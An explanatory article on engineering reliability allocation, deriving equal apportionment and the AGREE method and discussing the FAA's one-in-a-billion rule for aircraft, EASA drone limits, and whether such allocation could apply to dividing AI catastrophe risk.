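# Reliability allocation methods: dividing a system reliability goal among subsystems, and whether the methods carry over to AI hazards

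## What reliability allocation is and the model behind it

Reliability allocation, also called apportionment, is the step in engineering design that divides a system's reliability goal into goals for each of its subsystems. Military and aerospace engineers have practised it since the 1950s, mostly with five methods: equal apportionment, the AGREE method, the ARINC method, feasibility of objectives and cost-weighted allocation. All five use the same simple model of how a system fails but divide the goal differently.

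*MIL-HDBK-338B*, the US military's handbook on designing reliable electronics, gives the example of a truck that must have a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours. The transmission designers can't work from that figure alone. They need a target for the transmission, the engine designers need one for the engine, and a truck whose subsystems all meet their targets must reach 1,000 hours. Setting these targets may not be worth the effort for a product with few parts.

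### The series model

Reliability is the probability that a product performs its intended functions under stated conditions, without failure, for a specified period. This definition comes from the *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025), the current official guide for US weapons programmes, published by the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The specified period is the mission time, t. The reliability goal, R*, is the reliability the whole system must reach over that time.

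Most allocation methods start from a series system, which fails if any of its subsystems fails. The term describes function, not physical layout. A truck's fuel pump and gearbox are in series because the truck stops when either breaks.

The probability that every subsystem works is the probability that subsystem 1 works, times the probability that subsystem 2 works given that subsystem 1 does, and so on down the list. Now suppose that failures are independent, so that the failure of one part does not change the probability that another fails. Each conditional probability then equals the subsystem's own reliability, and the system's reliability is a plain product:

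R = R₁ · R₂ · … · Rₙ

The product shrinks quickly as the number of parts grows. A hundred parts that each work with probability 0.99 make a system that works with probability 0.37. For a system of a hundred equal parts to reach 0.90, each part has to work with probability about 0.9989.

Products are awkward to divide, and engineers usually turn them into sums by way of the failure rate, λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate is constant, a subsystem that is still running has a probability λ·Δt of failing in the next short interval Δt, however long it has run already. The probability of surviving a little longer is therefore R(t + Δt) = R(t)·(1 − λΔt). As Δt shrinks, this becomes the differential equation dR/dt = −λR. A subsystem that works at the start has R(0) = 1, and the solution is the exponential law:

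R(t) = e^(−λt)

The mean time between failures (MTBF) under this law is 1/λ. The probability that a system runs that long without failing is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, so the name misleads people who read it as a guaranteed life.

When every subsystem follows the exponential law and runs for the whole mission, the exponents in the product add up:

R(t) = e^(−λ₁t) · e^(−λ₂t) · … · e^(−λₙt) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t)

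Because failure rates add in a series system and MTBFs do not, allocation methods mostly use failure rates and convert back to MTBFs at the end.

Assuming a constant failure rate leaves out early failures from bad workmanship and later failures from wear. Pumps, motors and hydraulic components are the standard examples of parts that become more likely to fail with age. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering expects reviewers to check to what extent a contractor has studied the actual distribution of times to failure.

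### From a goal to an allowed rate, and the choice that remains

With the exponential law a goal becomes a budget. Setting R* = e^(−λ*t) and solving for λ*, the system's allowed failure rate, gives

λ* = −ln R* / t

For a goal of 0.90 over 20 hours, −ln 0.90 is 0.10536, and dividing by 20 gives λ* = 0.00527 failures per hour, or an MTBF of about 190 hours. The worked example in *MIL-HDBK-338B* has the same goal but rounds the rate to 0.005, which is slightly stricter than necessary and corresponds to a reliability of 0.905. A goal of 0.90 means little without its mission time, because the same reliability over six hours allows 0.0176 failures per hour, more than three times the rate for 20 hours.

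The subsystems' goals must satisfy the inequality

R₁ · R₂ · … · Rₙ ≥ R*

or, in rates, λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ ≤ λ*. One inequality cannot fix n unknowns. Even if the designers use up the whole budget and leave no margin, they can raise one subsystem's rate by any small amount and lower another's to match, so the number of solutions is infinite. For two subsystems, A and B, and the goal of 0.90 over 20 hours, these are three of them:

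| A's share of the allowed rate | A's rate per hour | A's reliability | B's rate per hour | B's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000527 | 0.9895 | 0.004741 | 0.9095 |
| 50% | 0.002634 | 0.9487 | 0.002634 | 0.9487 |
| 75% | 0.003951 | 0.9240 | 0.001317 | 0.9740 |

The truck's designers have the same freedom. An MTBF of 1,000 hours allows 0.001 failures per hour. If they divide this rate equally among five subsystems, the transmission is allowed 0.0002 failures per hour and must average 5,000 hours between failures. If they give the transmission half the total rate, it needs to average only 2,000 hours, but the other four subsystems must average 8,000 hours each if they share the rest equally.

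An allocation method is a rule for choosing how to divide the system goal, since the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Equal apportionment gives every subsystem the same goal. AGREE sets the shares by complexity and importance, ARINC uses past failure rates, and the feasibility-of-objectives method uses engineers' ratings. Cost-weighted allocation minimises the effort needed to meet the goals. *MIL-HDBK-338B* gives one test of whether a rule is sensible, which is that a simple subsystem with a proven record should receive a higher reliability goal than a complex one that has always done badly. The handbook treats the results as approximate guidelines for judging whether a design is feasible. If engineers cannot build a subsystem to its goal, they change the design and divide the system goal again.

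### Allocation and prediction

An allocation starts from the system's reliability goal and sets the failure rate each subsystem is allowed. It differs from a prediction, which uses parts, tests and experience to estimate the rate a subsystem will probably have. Engineers need both, because the design has a problem wherever the predicted rate exceeds the allocated one.

In *Handbook for Reliability and Maintainability Monitors*, a guide for US Air Force staff who supervised contractors, Allen, Barton and colleagues (1964) already expected each bidder to predict the reliability of the proposed design, compare it with the requirement, and state the equations, the assumptions and the sources of the failure rates. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering now prefers the word "estimate", because "prediction" suggests only statistical methods, while an estimate may also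 draw on field data and engineering judgement.

Predictions can be very wrong. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, known as DOT&E, published three cases in which the requirement, the supplier's prediction and the test result stand side by side. All three are Army systems, and the figures in DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) are mean hours between failures serious enough to abort the system's operation:

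| System | Required | Predicted | Observed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Integration Kit | 112 | 1,615 | 33 |
| Urban Unattended Ground Sensor | 105 | 4,187 | 25 |
| Tactical Unattended Ground Sensor | 127 | 1,258 | 52 |

Each system's predicted figure was at least nine times its requirement, but its test result was less than half the requirement. DOT&E chose these cases to illustrate poor reliability, so they are not a representative sample. By its count, 66 per cent of the programmes on its list that had finished initial operational testing met their reliability requirements. Still, the errors are large and uneven, with predictions overstating the observed figures by factors of 24 to 167. An engineer who bases subsystem shares on predicted rates carries errors of this kind into the allocation.

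### What engineers settle before they divide anything

Four things have to be in place first: the goal, the mission, the definition of failure and the block diagram.

A reliability goal needs a mission time and a profile of what the system does hour by hour during it. *MIL-HDBK-338B* describes an airborne fire-control system with a goal of 0.9 for a six-hour mission. The system spends five hours on standby and only a quarter of an hour in engagement, and checks and auxiliary power take up the rest. An engineer who assumed six hours at full power would be dividing the goal for a much harsher mission.

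Failure is easy to define for a function that either happens or doesn't, such as the ignition of a motor. It is harder to define for a quantity that drifts, such as a radar's power output, because someone has to decide what level is unacceptable. The handbook advises settling this early, partly to leave people less room to explain failures away after the test.

The reliability block diagram shows which subsystems the mission depends on and how. Blocks in a row are in series. Parallel branches represent redundancy, where duplicate parts are arranged so that the system fails only if all of them fail, and simply multiplying the reliabilities together no longer works. The diagram depends on the definition of failure. A truck's headlamps belong in the series if the mission is a night delivery, but not if the truck counts as failed only when it cannot move.

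### History and present standing

*A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the product rule to German missile work in the Second World War. The first ten V-1 missiles were reportedly all failures, despite good parts and careful assembly. The mathematician Robert Lusser derived the law that the reliability of a series system is the product of its components' reliabilities, which explained why a missile made of good components could still be unreliable. Høyland and Rausand note that the law is valid only under special assumptions, and the main one is that components fail independently. Lusser later worked at the US Army's Redstone Arsenal, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*.

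American interest in reliability grew out of the frequent failures of electron tubes in wartime communications equipment. In 1947 Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC) and Cornell University studied the failures of more than 100,000 tubes. The ARINC method, named after the company's offshoot ARINC Research, uses the kind of failure data such studies produce to divide a goal among subsystems. In 1950 the Department of Defense set up an ad hoc group on electronic reliability, which it made permanent in 1952 as the Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). The AGREE allocation method appears in the group's June 1957 report. Allen and colleagues date the practice of putting numerical reliability requirements in government contracts to the early 1950s.

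The methods reached most engineers through the military handbook MIL-HDBK-338. Its first edition, NPFC's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1984), was an extensive revision of a handbook that the Reliability Analysis Center had published in 1976. *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* followed in October 1988 and the B edition in October 1998. The two later editions share an inequality and several worked examples, but the 1998 edition leaves out the AGREE formula, which the 1988 edition gives between equal apportionment and ARINC.

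The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338 Revision B* (1998) is still current. Catalogues list validation notices for it from 2007 and May 2012, and the official guide of December 2025 still cites it. Its guidance is not binding.

The binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a policy instruction that remains in force under the department's new name, the Department of War. It requires the lead systems engineer on every defence acquisition programme to plan and run a reliability programme whose products include allocations, block diagrams, predictions, and failure definitions and scoring criteria, according to the passage quoted on the *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering* page of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists no change to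 the instruction in its entries from November 2024 to April 2026.

Contracts can also invoke an industry standard, which ranks below the instruction. The department cancelled MIL-STD-785B, its own standard for reliability programmes, in 1998 and had no suitable replacement for ten years. SAE International's *Reliability Program Standard for Systems Design, Development, and Manufacturing* (GEIA-STD-0009) came out in November 2008, and the department adopted it for voluntary use in August 2009. But in 2010 the head of DOT&E argued that every contract should require at least the standard's engineering practices. SAE International published the current revision, GEIA-STD-0009A, in May 2020, and the Space and Missile Systems Center has adapted it for the ground segment of military space systems. Under the standard, developers and their customers choose the reliability methods, so an engineer producing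 an allocation still has to decide which rule to use.

### What the choice of a method commits an engineer to

That decision turns on independence, on knowledge of failure rates and on the cost of improvement.

All five methods use the product rule, which assumes that parts fail independently. This assumption is false when one event or defect makes several parts fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

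The methods vary greatly in how much data they require. Equal apportionment requires only the number of subsystems, whereas ARINC requires a failure rate for each. Even when failure rates are available, they may be the wrong ones to use. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering warns against using the specified reliability of off-the-shelf equipment when field data are available. Suppose the truck's engine has a specified rate of 0.0002 failures per hour but a field rate of 0.0005. That leaves 0.0005 for the other subsystems, whereas a designer who relied on the specified rate would have allocated them 0.0008.

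Cost matters because an allocation should use resources as economically as possible, and removing one failure per thousand hours may be cheap in one subsystem and very expensive in another. Cost-weighted allocation includes cost explicitly through an effort function, which gives the cost of raising a subsystem from its present reliability to a higher one. The other methods leave cost out or use a proxy for it, such as complexity.

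Whether the arithmetic can carry over to AI depends on the same assumptions. The hazard sources would be either routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe or the models and developers that contribute to the total risk. To divide a tolerable probability of catastrophe among them, a regulator would need to know whether they fail independently, the rate at which each now contributes, and the cost of lowering that rate.

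## Equal apportionment: the same share for every subsystem

Equal apportionment gives every subsystem in a series system the same reliability goal. If n subsystems each have reliability r, the product rule makes the system's reliability rⁿ. Setting rⁿ equal to R* and solving for r gives the goal for each subsystem i:

R*ᵢ = (R*)^(1/n)

In failure rates the root becomes a division. The nth root of e^(−λ*t) is e^(−(λ*/n)t), so the allowed rate for each subsystem is

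λ*ᵢ = λ* / n

and its share is 1/n. The first form works for any pattern of failure over time, including wear, because it uses only the probability of getting through the mission. The second needs constant failure rates and subsystems that all run for the whole mission.

*MIL-HDBK-338B* gives the example of a communication system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder in series. Separate teams will develop the three subsystems, which are equally expensive to develop. The system reliability goal is 0.729, so each team must reach the cube root of that, 0.90.

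The handbook gives no mission time for this system, which is enough for taking the root but not for calculating failure rates. If the mission lasts ten hours, the system failure rate λ* is −ln 0.729 / 10, or 0.0316 failures per hour. Each subsystem is allotted a third of that, 0.0105, so it must average about 95 hours between failures for the system to average 32.

When the goal is close to 1, each subsystem's allowed probability of failure is approximately the system's allowed probability of failure divided by n. For example, ten subsystems with a joint goal of 0.999 may each fail with a probability of about 0.0001. This approximation is always slightly too strict. For the communication system, it gives each subsystem an allowed failure probability of 0.0903, compared with the exact figure of 0.10.

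### When equal shares are reasonable

The handbook recommends the method when engineers know almost nothing about a system except that it will have n subsystems in series. Nothing yet distinguishes the transmitter from the coder, so engineers have no reason to give either one a harder goal. The example also states that all three subsystems are equally expensive to develop, which removes the most obvious reason for unequal goals.

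Both conditions usually stop holding as soon as design begins. The handbook says a "prime weakness" of the method is that the goals don't reflect how hard each one is to meet. Suppose the engineers learn that the transmitter will probably reach 0.80, the receiver 0.95 and the coder 0.97. The product is 0.737, so the system would already meet its goal of 0.729. Equal apportionment still leaves the transmitter team 0.10 short of its target, and the team may spend heavily to halve the transmitter's failure probability when the system doesn't need it. The receiver and coder teams have beaten their targets, but the method has no step for transferring their surplus to the transmitter.

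### How the division into subsystems changes the goals

The only input besides R* is n, which depends on how someone draws the block diagram. Suppose the transmitter team lists its product as three subsystems: a power supply, a modulator and an amplifier. The hardware is the same, but n is now 5, and the goal for each subsystem is the fifth root of 0.729, or 0.939.

| | Goal with three subsystems | Goal with five subsystems |
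|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 0.900 | 0.939 |
| Coder | 0.900 | 0.939 |
| Transmitter as a whole | 0.900 | 0.827 |

The receiver team must cut its failure probability from 10 per cent to 6.1 per cent because another team redrew its part of the diagram. The transmitter's combined goal falls to 0.939³, or 0.827, and its share of the allowed failure rate rises from one third to three fifths. In general, splitting one of n subsystems into k parts reduces every other subsystem's share from 1/n to 1/(n + k − 1). A supplier who wants an easier goal therefore has a reason to list more parts. A list of AI hazards can be manipulated in the same way, and there is no circuit diagram to limit how the hazards are divided.

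Engineers can protect the other teams by allocating in stages, since the handbook allows them to repeat the process at each lower level of the system. If they first give the transmitter 0.90 and then divide that goal equally among its three parts, each part gets 0.965 and the receiver keeps its 0.90. But the amplifier's goal is now 0.965 instead of the 0.939 it got from single-stage division, even though both methods use equal apportionment and the five parts are the same.

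### One in a billion: equal shares in aircraft certification

The best-known use of equal apportionment is the rule that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems may have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the history of this limit. The document is an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that describes one acceptable way to comply with section 25.1309, the agency's safety rule for transport aircraft.

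The rule divides the goal among failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that one or more failures can cause. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The conditions are in series in the sense that any one of them is enough to cause the accident.

The British aviation authority began the derivation in the 1960s, when it wrote the standard for Concorde. It put the probability of a severe accident from all causes at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10 per cent of such accidents. The total probability of severe accidents caused by systems should therefore be no more than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The authority did not yet set a figure for an individual catastrophic condition.

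During certification it found that analysing every hazard, to show that all of them together stayed under 10⁻⁷, was onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions caused by its systems and gave each an equal part:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is λ*/n with n fixed in advance. The FAA adopted the substance of the British guidance in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982. Later that decade, it aligned its figures with the European authorities' figures.

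The European guidance of the time, *AMJ 25.1309*, gives the practical reason for a fixed share. Engineers cannot tell whether an aircraft meets the total of 10⁻⁷ until they have analysed all its systems together numerically. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each condition, hydraulics engineers can judge their own design without waiting for the electrical analysis. The guidance also states that the figure of about 100 is an arbitrary assumption. The current guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as restated by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), contains the same derivation and also describes the figure as arbitrary.

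Accounts differ on the starting point. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, uses the accident record of the 1970s, which he puts at roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and he explains the reduction to one per ten million as a deliberate improvement on the record. In the FAA's version, the total matches the estimated rate. Both versions use 10⁻⁷, the 10 per cent and the hundred conditions.

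The choice of one hundred affects how much risk the whole aircraft may carry. If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions and each just meets its limit, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times what the British authority intended. If it has 20, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the manufacturer has met a standard five times stricter than intended.

In the communication system, a team that split its product made everyone else's goal harder. In an aircraft, because n is fixed, splitting one condition into three leaves the limit for every other condition at 10⁻⁹ and triples what the original condition may contribute. The number of conditions depends on the level of description. Vincent notes that only a few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays in instrument flight. The FAA lets manufacturers look for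 failure conditions at the level of the aircraft, the system or the equipment, and the lists get longer at lower levels.

The FAA's method limits this freedom by requiring engineers to add up the probabilities of every combination of failures that leads to the same condition and compare the sum with 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer therefore cannot treat each combination as a separate condition and claim a share for each. In the circular's example, seven combinations can cause the same condition on flights of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the condition just fits within its share.

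### What the 2024 revision kept

When the FAA revised the rule and the circular in August 2024, it kept the probability figures, which it says are unchanged from those derived for Concorde. It defends them on the grounds that the safety aircraft have achieved in service remains acceptable. This is good evidence for the regulatory system as a whole, but weaker evidence for the assumed number of one hundred, because the FAA credits that record to fail-safe design and to qualitative and numerical guidance used together. Aircraft could be this safe even if the assumed number were several times too high or too low.

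Under the revision, a calculated probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and the FAA may accept a factor larger than three case by case. If a hundred conditions each had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The circular's objectives for catastrophic conditions also set no limit on the total probability across all conditions. They require that no single failure causes such a condition, that each condition is extremely improbable, and that manufacturers deal with significant latent failures, which can stay hidden from the crew. The FAA adds that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The original system goal of 10⁻⁷ is now only the historical origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure.

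A fleet calculation shows the difference between one condition's share and the total. The FAA defines an extremely improbable condition as one that is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. Over that time, one condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour produces 0.06 expected events, which fits the definition, but a hundred such conditions together produce six.

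The 2024 changes were mostly outside the arithmetic. The FAA added a "hazardous" category between major and catastrophic, with a limit of about 10⁻⁷ per condition, which aligns its categories with EASA's. It also set criteria for cases where one hidden failure leaves the aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. In the circular's example of seven combinations, three break these criteria even though the condition as a whole is within 10⁻⁹. The allocated number is therefore only one of several tests, and the FAA warns that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

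### Drones and air taxis

Regulators have had to decide whether the same share suits aircraft very different from Concorde. For air taxis that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas, EASA planned to keep the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic condition, according to Vincent. If such an aircraft has only 30 of these conditions, its total limit is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is stricter than the total used to derive the airliner rule.

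EASA proposed looser limits for high-risk drones. Its draft guidance set the allowed probability of a catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁸ per hour for SAIL VI, the highest of the six risk levels in the European drone rules. EASA received 106 comments from 12 commenters in the summer of 2024, and several questioned the reasoning behind the thresholds and raised concerns that they were arbitrary.

The complaint is easy to understand from the formula. A limit of 10⁻⁸ follows from a total of 10⁻⁷ and ten conditions, or from a total of 10⁻⁶ and a hundred conditions. The first would mean that a drone is simpler than an airliner, which is a claim about engineering, and the second that society tolerates more drone crashes, which is a claim about acceptable risk. A critic can't tell from the limit alone which claim to dispute. In its final guidance, EASA traces the objectives to an operational safety objective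 under the general European drone regulation, so they come from a scheme for rating operations, not from a count of conditions on a particular aircraft.

An allocation covers only the hazards on its list, and someone has to control the remaining ones by other means. The guidance to EASA's *SC-RPAS.1309*, an earlier set of conditions for remotely piloted aircraft, leaves out the function that detects and avoids other traffic. EASA handles that hazard by restricting the aircraft's use, for example by confining it to segregated airspace.

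### Independence, knowledge and cost

Dependence between subsystem failures affects equal apportionment less than the product rule's assumption of independence suggests. If three subsystems in series each have a reliability of 0.90, the system works with probability 0.729 when their failures are independent, 0.90 when they always fail together, and 0.70 in the worst case, when no two ever fail on the same mission. A series system's probability of failure cannot exceed the sum of its subsystems' failure probabilities, however the failures are related. A hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each therefore total at most 10⁻⁷, even if they share causes.

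Independence is critical one level down, where manufacturers use redundancy to reach 10⁻⁹. If two duplicate channels each have a 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in an hour and fail independently, the probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁹. If one failure in a hundred disables both, that probability rises to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times the limit. The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice, and it expects separate studies of installation errors, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and mistakes common to several parts. In the proposed rule that preceded the 2024 revision, the FAA counted any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, this definition requires the manufacturer to show that failures that would be catastrophic together are independent.

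Equal apportionment sets the goals without any failure rates, but an engineer still needs data to show that a subsystem meets its goal. No test programme can directly observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Vincent points out that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid over an aircraft's operational life. He argues that manufacturers should test these assumptions continually against operational data from new aircraft. Such checks could correct the failure rates of particular parts and, over time, replace the assumed figure of one hundred with an actual count.

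Equal shares are the cheapest division only if all the subsystems have the same costs and each further reduction in failure rate costs more than the last. Suppose two subsystems share an allowed rate of 0.004 failures per hour, and the cost of each is inversely proportional to the rate it must meet. If their costs are identical, 0.002 each is the best division. If one is nine times as expensive as the other at any given rate, allowing it 0.003 and the other 0.001 costs a fifth less than equal shares. An engineer who knows only the number of subsystems can't find that saving. The AGREE method starts with a count of the parts in each subsystem, which is usually the easiest additional information to get.

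## The AGREE method: shares by complexity and importance

The AGREE method divides a reliability goal among subsystems according to how complex each one is and how likely its failure is to make the whole system fail. A subsystem gets an easier goal if it is more complex or if the rest of the system can usually carry on without it. An advisory group devised the method for electronics.

### The two inputs

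Complexity is the number of modules in a subsystem, nᵢ. NPFC's 1988 handbook describes a module as a basic electronic building block made up of a group of parts. In equipment with electron tubes, engineers found about 15 other parts for every tube, so they treated a tube and those parts as one module and only had to count tubes. The handbook calls this a "fictitious way of partitioning an electronic system", since nobody builds the equipment in such units. The count is used only to compare subsystems.

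Under equal apportionment, a team that redraws its transmitter as three blocks changes every other team's goal. The AGREE method prevents this by counting modules, since the three blocks contain the same modules as the original one. But a team that adds modules still gets an easier requirement. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation*, an online tutorial, gives an example with four essential subsystems of 20 modules each and a system reliability goal of 0.90 for a four-hour mission. Each subsystem must average 152 hours between failures. If one of them grows to 40 modules, its requirement drops to 95 hours and the requirement for each of the other three rises to 190.

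The importance factor, wᵢ, is the probability that the subsystem's failure makes the whole system fail. A truck's engine has an importance of 1. If the navigation unit fails, the truck misses its delivery only when the driver doesn't know the route. If that happens on one delivery in five, the unit's importance is 0.2. Estimating this probability is manageable for a truck but much harder for an AI hazard.

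The handbook presents AGREE as a method for series systems, but a subsystem with an importance below 1 is not strictly in series. An importance of 0.2 implies that the system usually has another way to operate that the block diagram does not show.

### Deriving the formula

The method starts from the idea that every module contributes equally to the system's success. If the system has N modules in all, each one contributes a factor of (R*)^(1/N), and a subsystem with nᵢ modules contributes

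(R*)^(nᵢ/N)

These factors multiply to R*, because the module counts add up to N.

The next step is to connect this factor to the subsystem's own reliability. Let tᵢ be the time the subsystem runs during the mission and θᵢ its allotted MTBF. Under the exponential law it fails during the mission with probability 1 − e^(−tᵢ/θᵢ). Only a fraction wᵢ of these failures make the system fail, so the probability that subsystem i does not cause a system failure is 1 minus wᵢ times that figure. Setting this equal to the subsystem's factor gives the exact equation:

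1 − wᵢ(1 − e^(−tᵢ/θᵢ)) = (R*)^(nᵢ/N)

For small x, 1 − e^(−x) is close to x. Applying this to the subsystem's failure probability turns it into tᵢ/θᵢ. The right-hand side equals e^(−(nᵢ/N)(−ln R*)), so 1 minus it is close to (nᵢ/N)(−ln R*). The equation becomes

wᵢ·tᵢ/θᵢ = (nᵢ/N)(−ln R*)

and solving for θᵢ gives the AGREE formula:

θᵢ = N·wᵢ·tᵢ / (nᵢ(−ln R*))

The subsystem's reliability goal is then e^(−tᵢ/θᵢ). Substituting the formula for θᵢ cancels the operating time and leaves

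R*ᵢ = (R*)^(nᵢ/(N·wᵢ))

A subsystem that runs for one hour of a ten-hour mission therefore has the same reliability goal as one that runs throughout, but needs only a tenth of the MTBF to meet it. This fits a warning in SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide to reliability and maintainability, that it is incorrect to give an item a relatively low reliability simply because it is little used.

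### The handbook's four subsystems

NPFC's handbook works through a fictitious system with a goal of 0.90. All four subsystems run for the full four hours, N is 300 and −ln 0.90 is 0.1054. For the first subsystem,

θ₁ = (300 × 0.7 × 4) / (20 × 0.1054) = 398 hours

and e^(−4/398) is 0.990. The same steps give the other rows. The last column is the probability that the subsystem does not make the system fail, 1 − wᵢ(1 − R*ᵢ).

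| Subsystem | Modules | Importance | Allotted MTBF (hours) | Allotted reliability | Probability of not failing the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7 | 398 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 190 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.8 | 46 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.2 | 46 | 0.916 | 0.983 |

The handbook gives 0.915 for the last two subsystems because it first rounds their MTBF down to 45 hours. Their goals are identical because the goal depends only on the number of modules divided by importance, which is 250 for both (200/0.8 and 50/0.2).

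The system meets its goal of 0.90, because the figures in the last column multiply to 0.901. The four allotted reliabilities multiply to only 0.813, but that is the probability that no subsystem fails, and this system survives many subsystem failures.

Varuvel and Pruno (2019), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that AGREE misses the target reliability whenever any importance factor is below 1. This is true of the plain product of the subsystem reliabilities, but the formula always meets the target once importance is counted. The probability in the last column is a weighted average of 1 and e^(−tᵢ/θᵢ), with weights 1 − wᵢ and wᵢ. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, this average is always at least e^(−wᵢ·tᵢ/θᵢ), which equals the subsystem's factor, (R*)^(nᵢ/N). The objection therefore applies only if the customer counts every subsystem failure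 as a system failure, in which case every importance factor should have been 1.

The allotted failure rates can mislead in the same way. In the handbook's example they add up to 0.052 per hour, about twice the system's allowed 0.026. PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations*, a help page for current engineering software, warns that the rates need not add up to the system's rate when importance and operating times differ. An engineer can check an AGREE allocation by multiplying each rate by the subsystem's importance and operating time. These products always add up to −ln R*.

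### When importance is very low

The approximation is exact at an importance of 1 and gets worse as importance falls. Solving the exact equation for the subsystem's reliability gives

R*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − (R*)^(nᵢ/N)) / wᵢ

The numerator is the probability of system failure that the subsystem is allowed to cause. For subsystem 4, which has 50 of the 300 modules, it is 0.0174. Only this subsystem's importance changes in the table.

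| Importance of subsystem 4 | Goal from the AGREE formula | Goal from the exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 0.02 | 0.416 | 0.130 |
| 0.01 | 0.173 | no solution |

In the last row, the exact equation would need a negative reliability. Even if subsystem 4 failed on every mission, it would cause the system to fail with a probability of only 0.01, less than the 0.0174 it is allowed, so the system would still meet its goal. The equation has no valid solution whenever wᵢ is less than 1 − (R*)^(nᵢ/N).

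The AGREE formula doesn't show this, because it gives a positive MTBF for any importance above zero. At an importance of 0.01 the result is 2.3 hours, which looks like a real requirement but has no basis in the system goal. An engineer who gets such a figure should take the subsystem out of the allocation and set its goal on other grounds, such as the cost of repairs. Its unused allowance can go to the other subsystems. ReliaSoft's *AGREE Allocation Model*, the help page for another commercial program, describes an importance scale that goes down to 0 for a block whose failure causes no problems, and at that value the formula gives an MTBF of zero.

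The simplest correction is to use the exact equation, as Reliability Analytics appears to do. In its example of four subsystems with 20 modules each, reducing one subsystem's importance to 0.1 cuts its allotted MTBF from 152 hours to 13, which matches the exact equation, whereas the AGREE formula gives 15. But the exact equation still has no solution at very low importance, and it leaves no margin for error in the importance factor.

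Wang, Jia and colleagues (2009), in *Improvement of agree allocation method*, criticised AGREE's range of application and the way it represents importance. They introduced two measures, a "fault damage degree" and a "fault influence degree". AGREE's importance factor is a single probability, which is a crude description of a subsystem whose failure sometimes ends the mission and sometimes only degrades it.

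*Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025), a review, rates the method's accuracy as low for redundant systems. For example, suppose two duplicate channels each fail independently with probability 0.1, and the system fails only if both do, so its failure probability is 0.01. One channel's failure matters only if the other has also failed, so each channel's importance equals the other's failure probability, 0.1, which the allocation was supposed to determine. Entering the channels separately also counts the double failure twice, giving a system failure probability of about 0.02. Engineers can avoid both problems by treating the pair as one block with an importance of 1, then dividing the block's goal between the channels in a separate step.

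### What to count instead of tubes

By 1988 few designers still counted tubes. NPFC's handbook says that the definition of a module must expand to include solid-state devices, but it does not supply a new one. Ten years later, *MIL-HDBK-338B* still refers to "six different approaches" to allocation but describes only four, leaving out AGREE and dynamic programming, an optimisation technique. However, it still lists functional complexity and parts counts among the considerations in a typical allocation.

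Commercial software still uses the AGREE formula but counts a different unit. PTC counts the items in each subassembly. ReliaSoft counts "sub-elements" and, for experimental purposes, lets the user enter a different number from the one in the design.

The choice of counting unit can change the goals considerably. Suppose a processor unit has two circuit boards with 400 parts, a power unit has two boards with 100 parts, both units are essential, and their joint goal is 0.90. Counting boards gives each unit a goal of 0.949. Counting parts gives the processor unit 0.919 and the power unit 0.979, so the power unit's allowed failure probability falls from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Neither count is obviously right. Counting parts gives a large integrated circuit the same weight as a resistor, and the 15-to-1 ratio that made tubes a fair counting unit has no general equivalent for chips.

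A related problem is that a team that lists every connector will seem to have a more complex product than one that lists only its boards. PTC recommends the method for designs broken down into exactly three levels, and advises that it may not fit a design with both deep and shallow branches.

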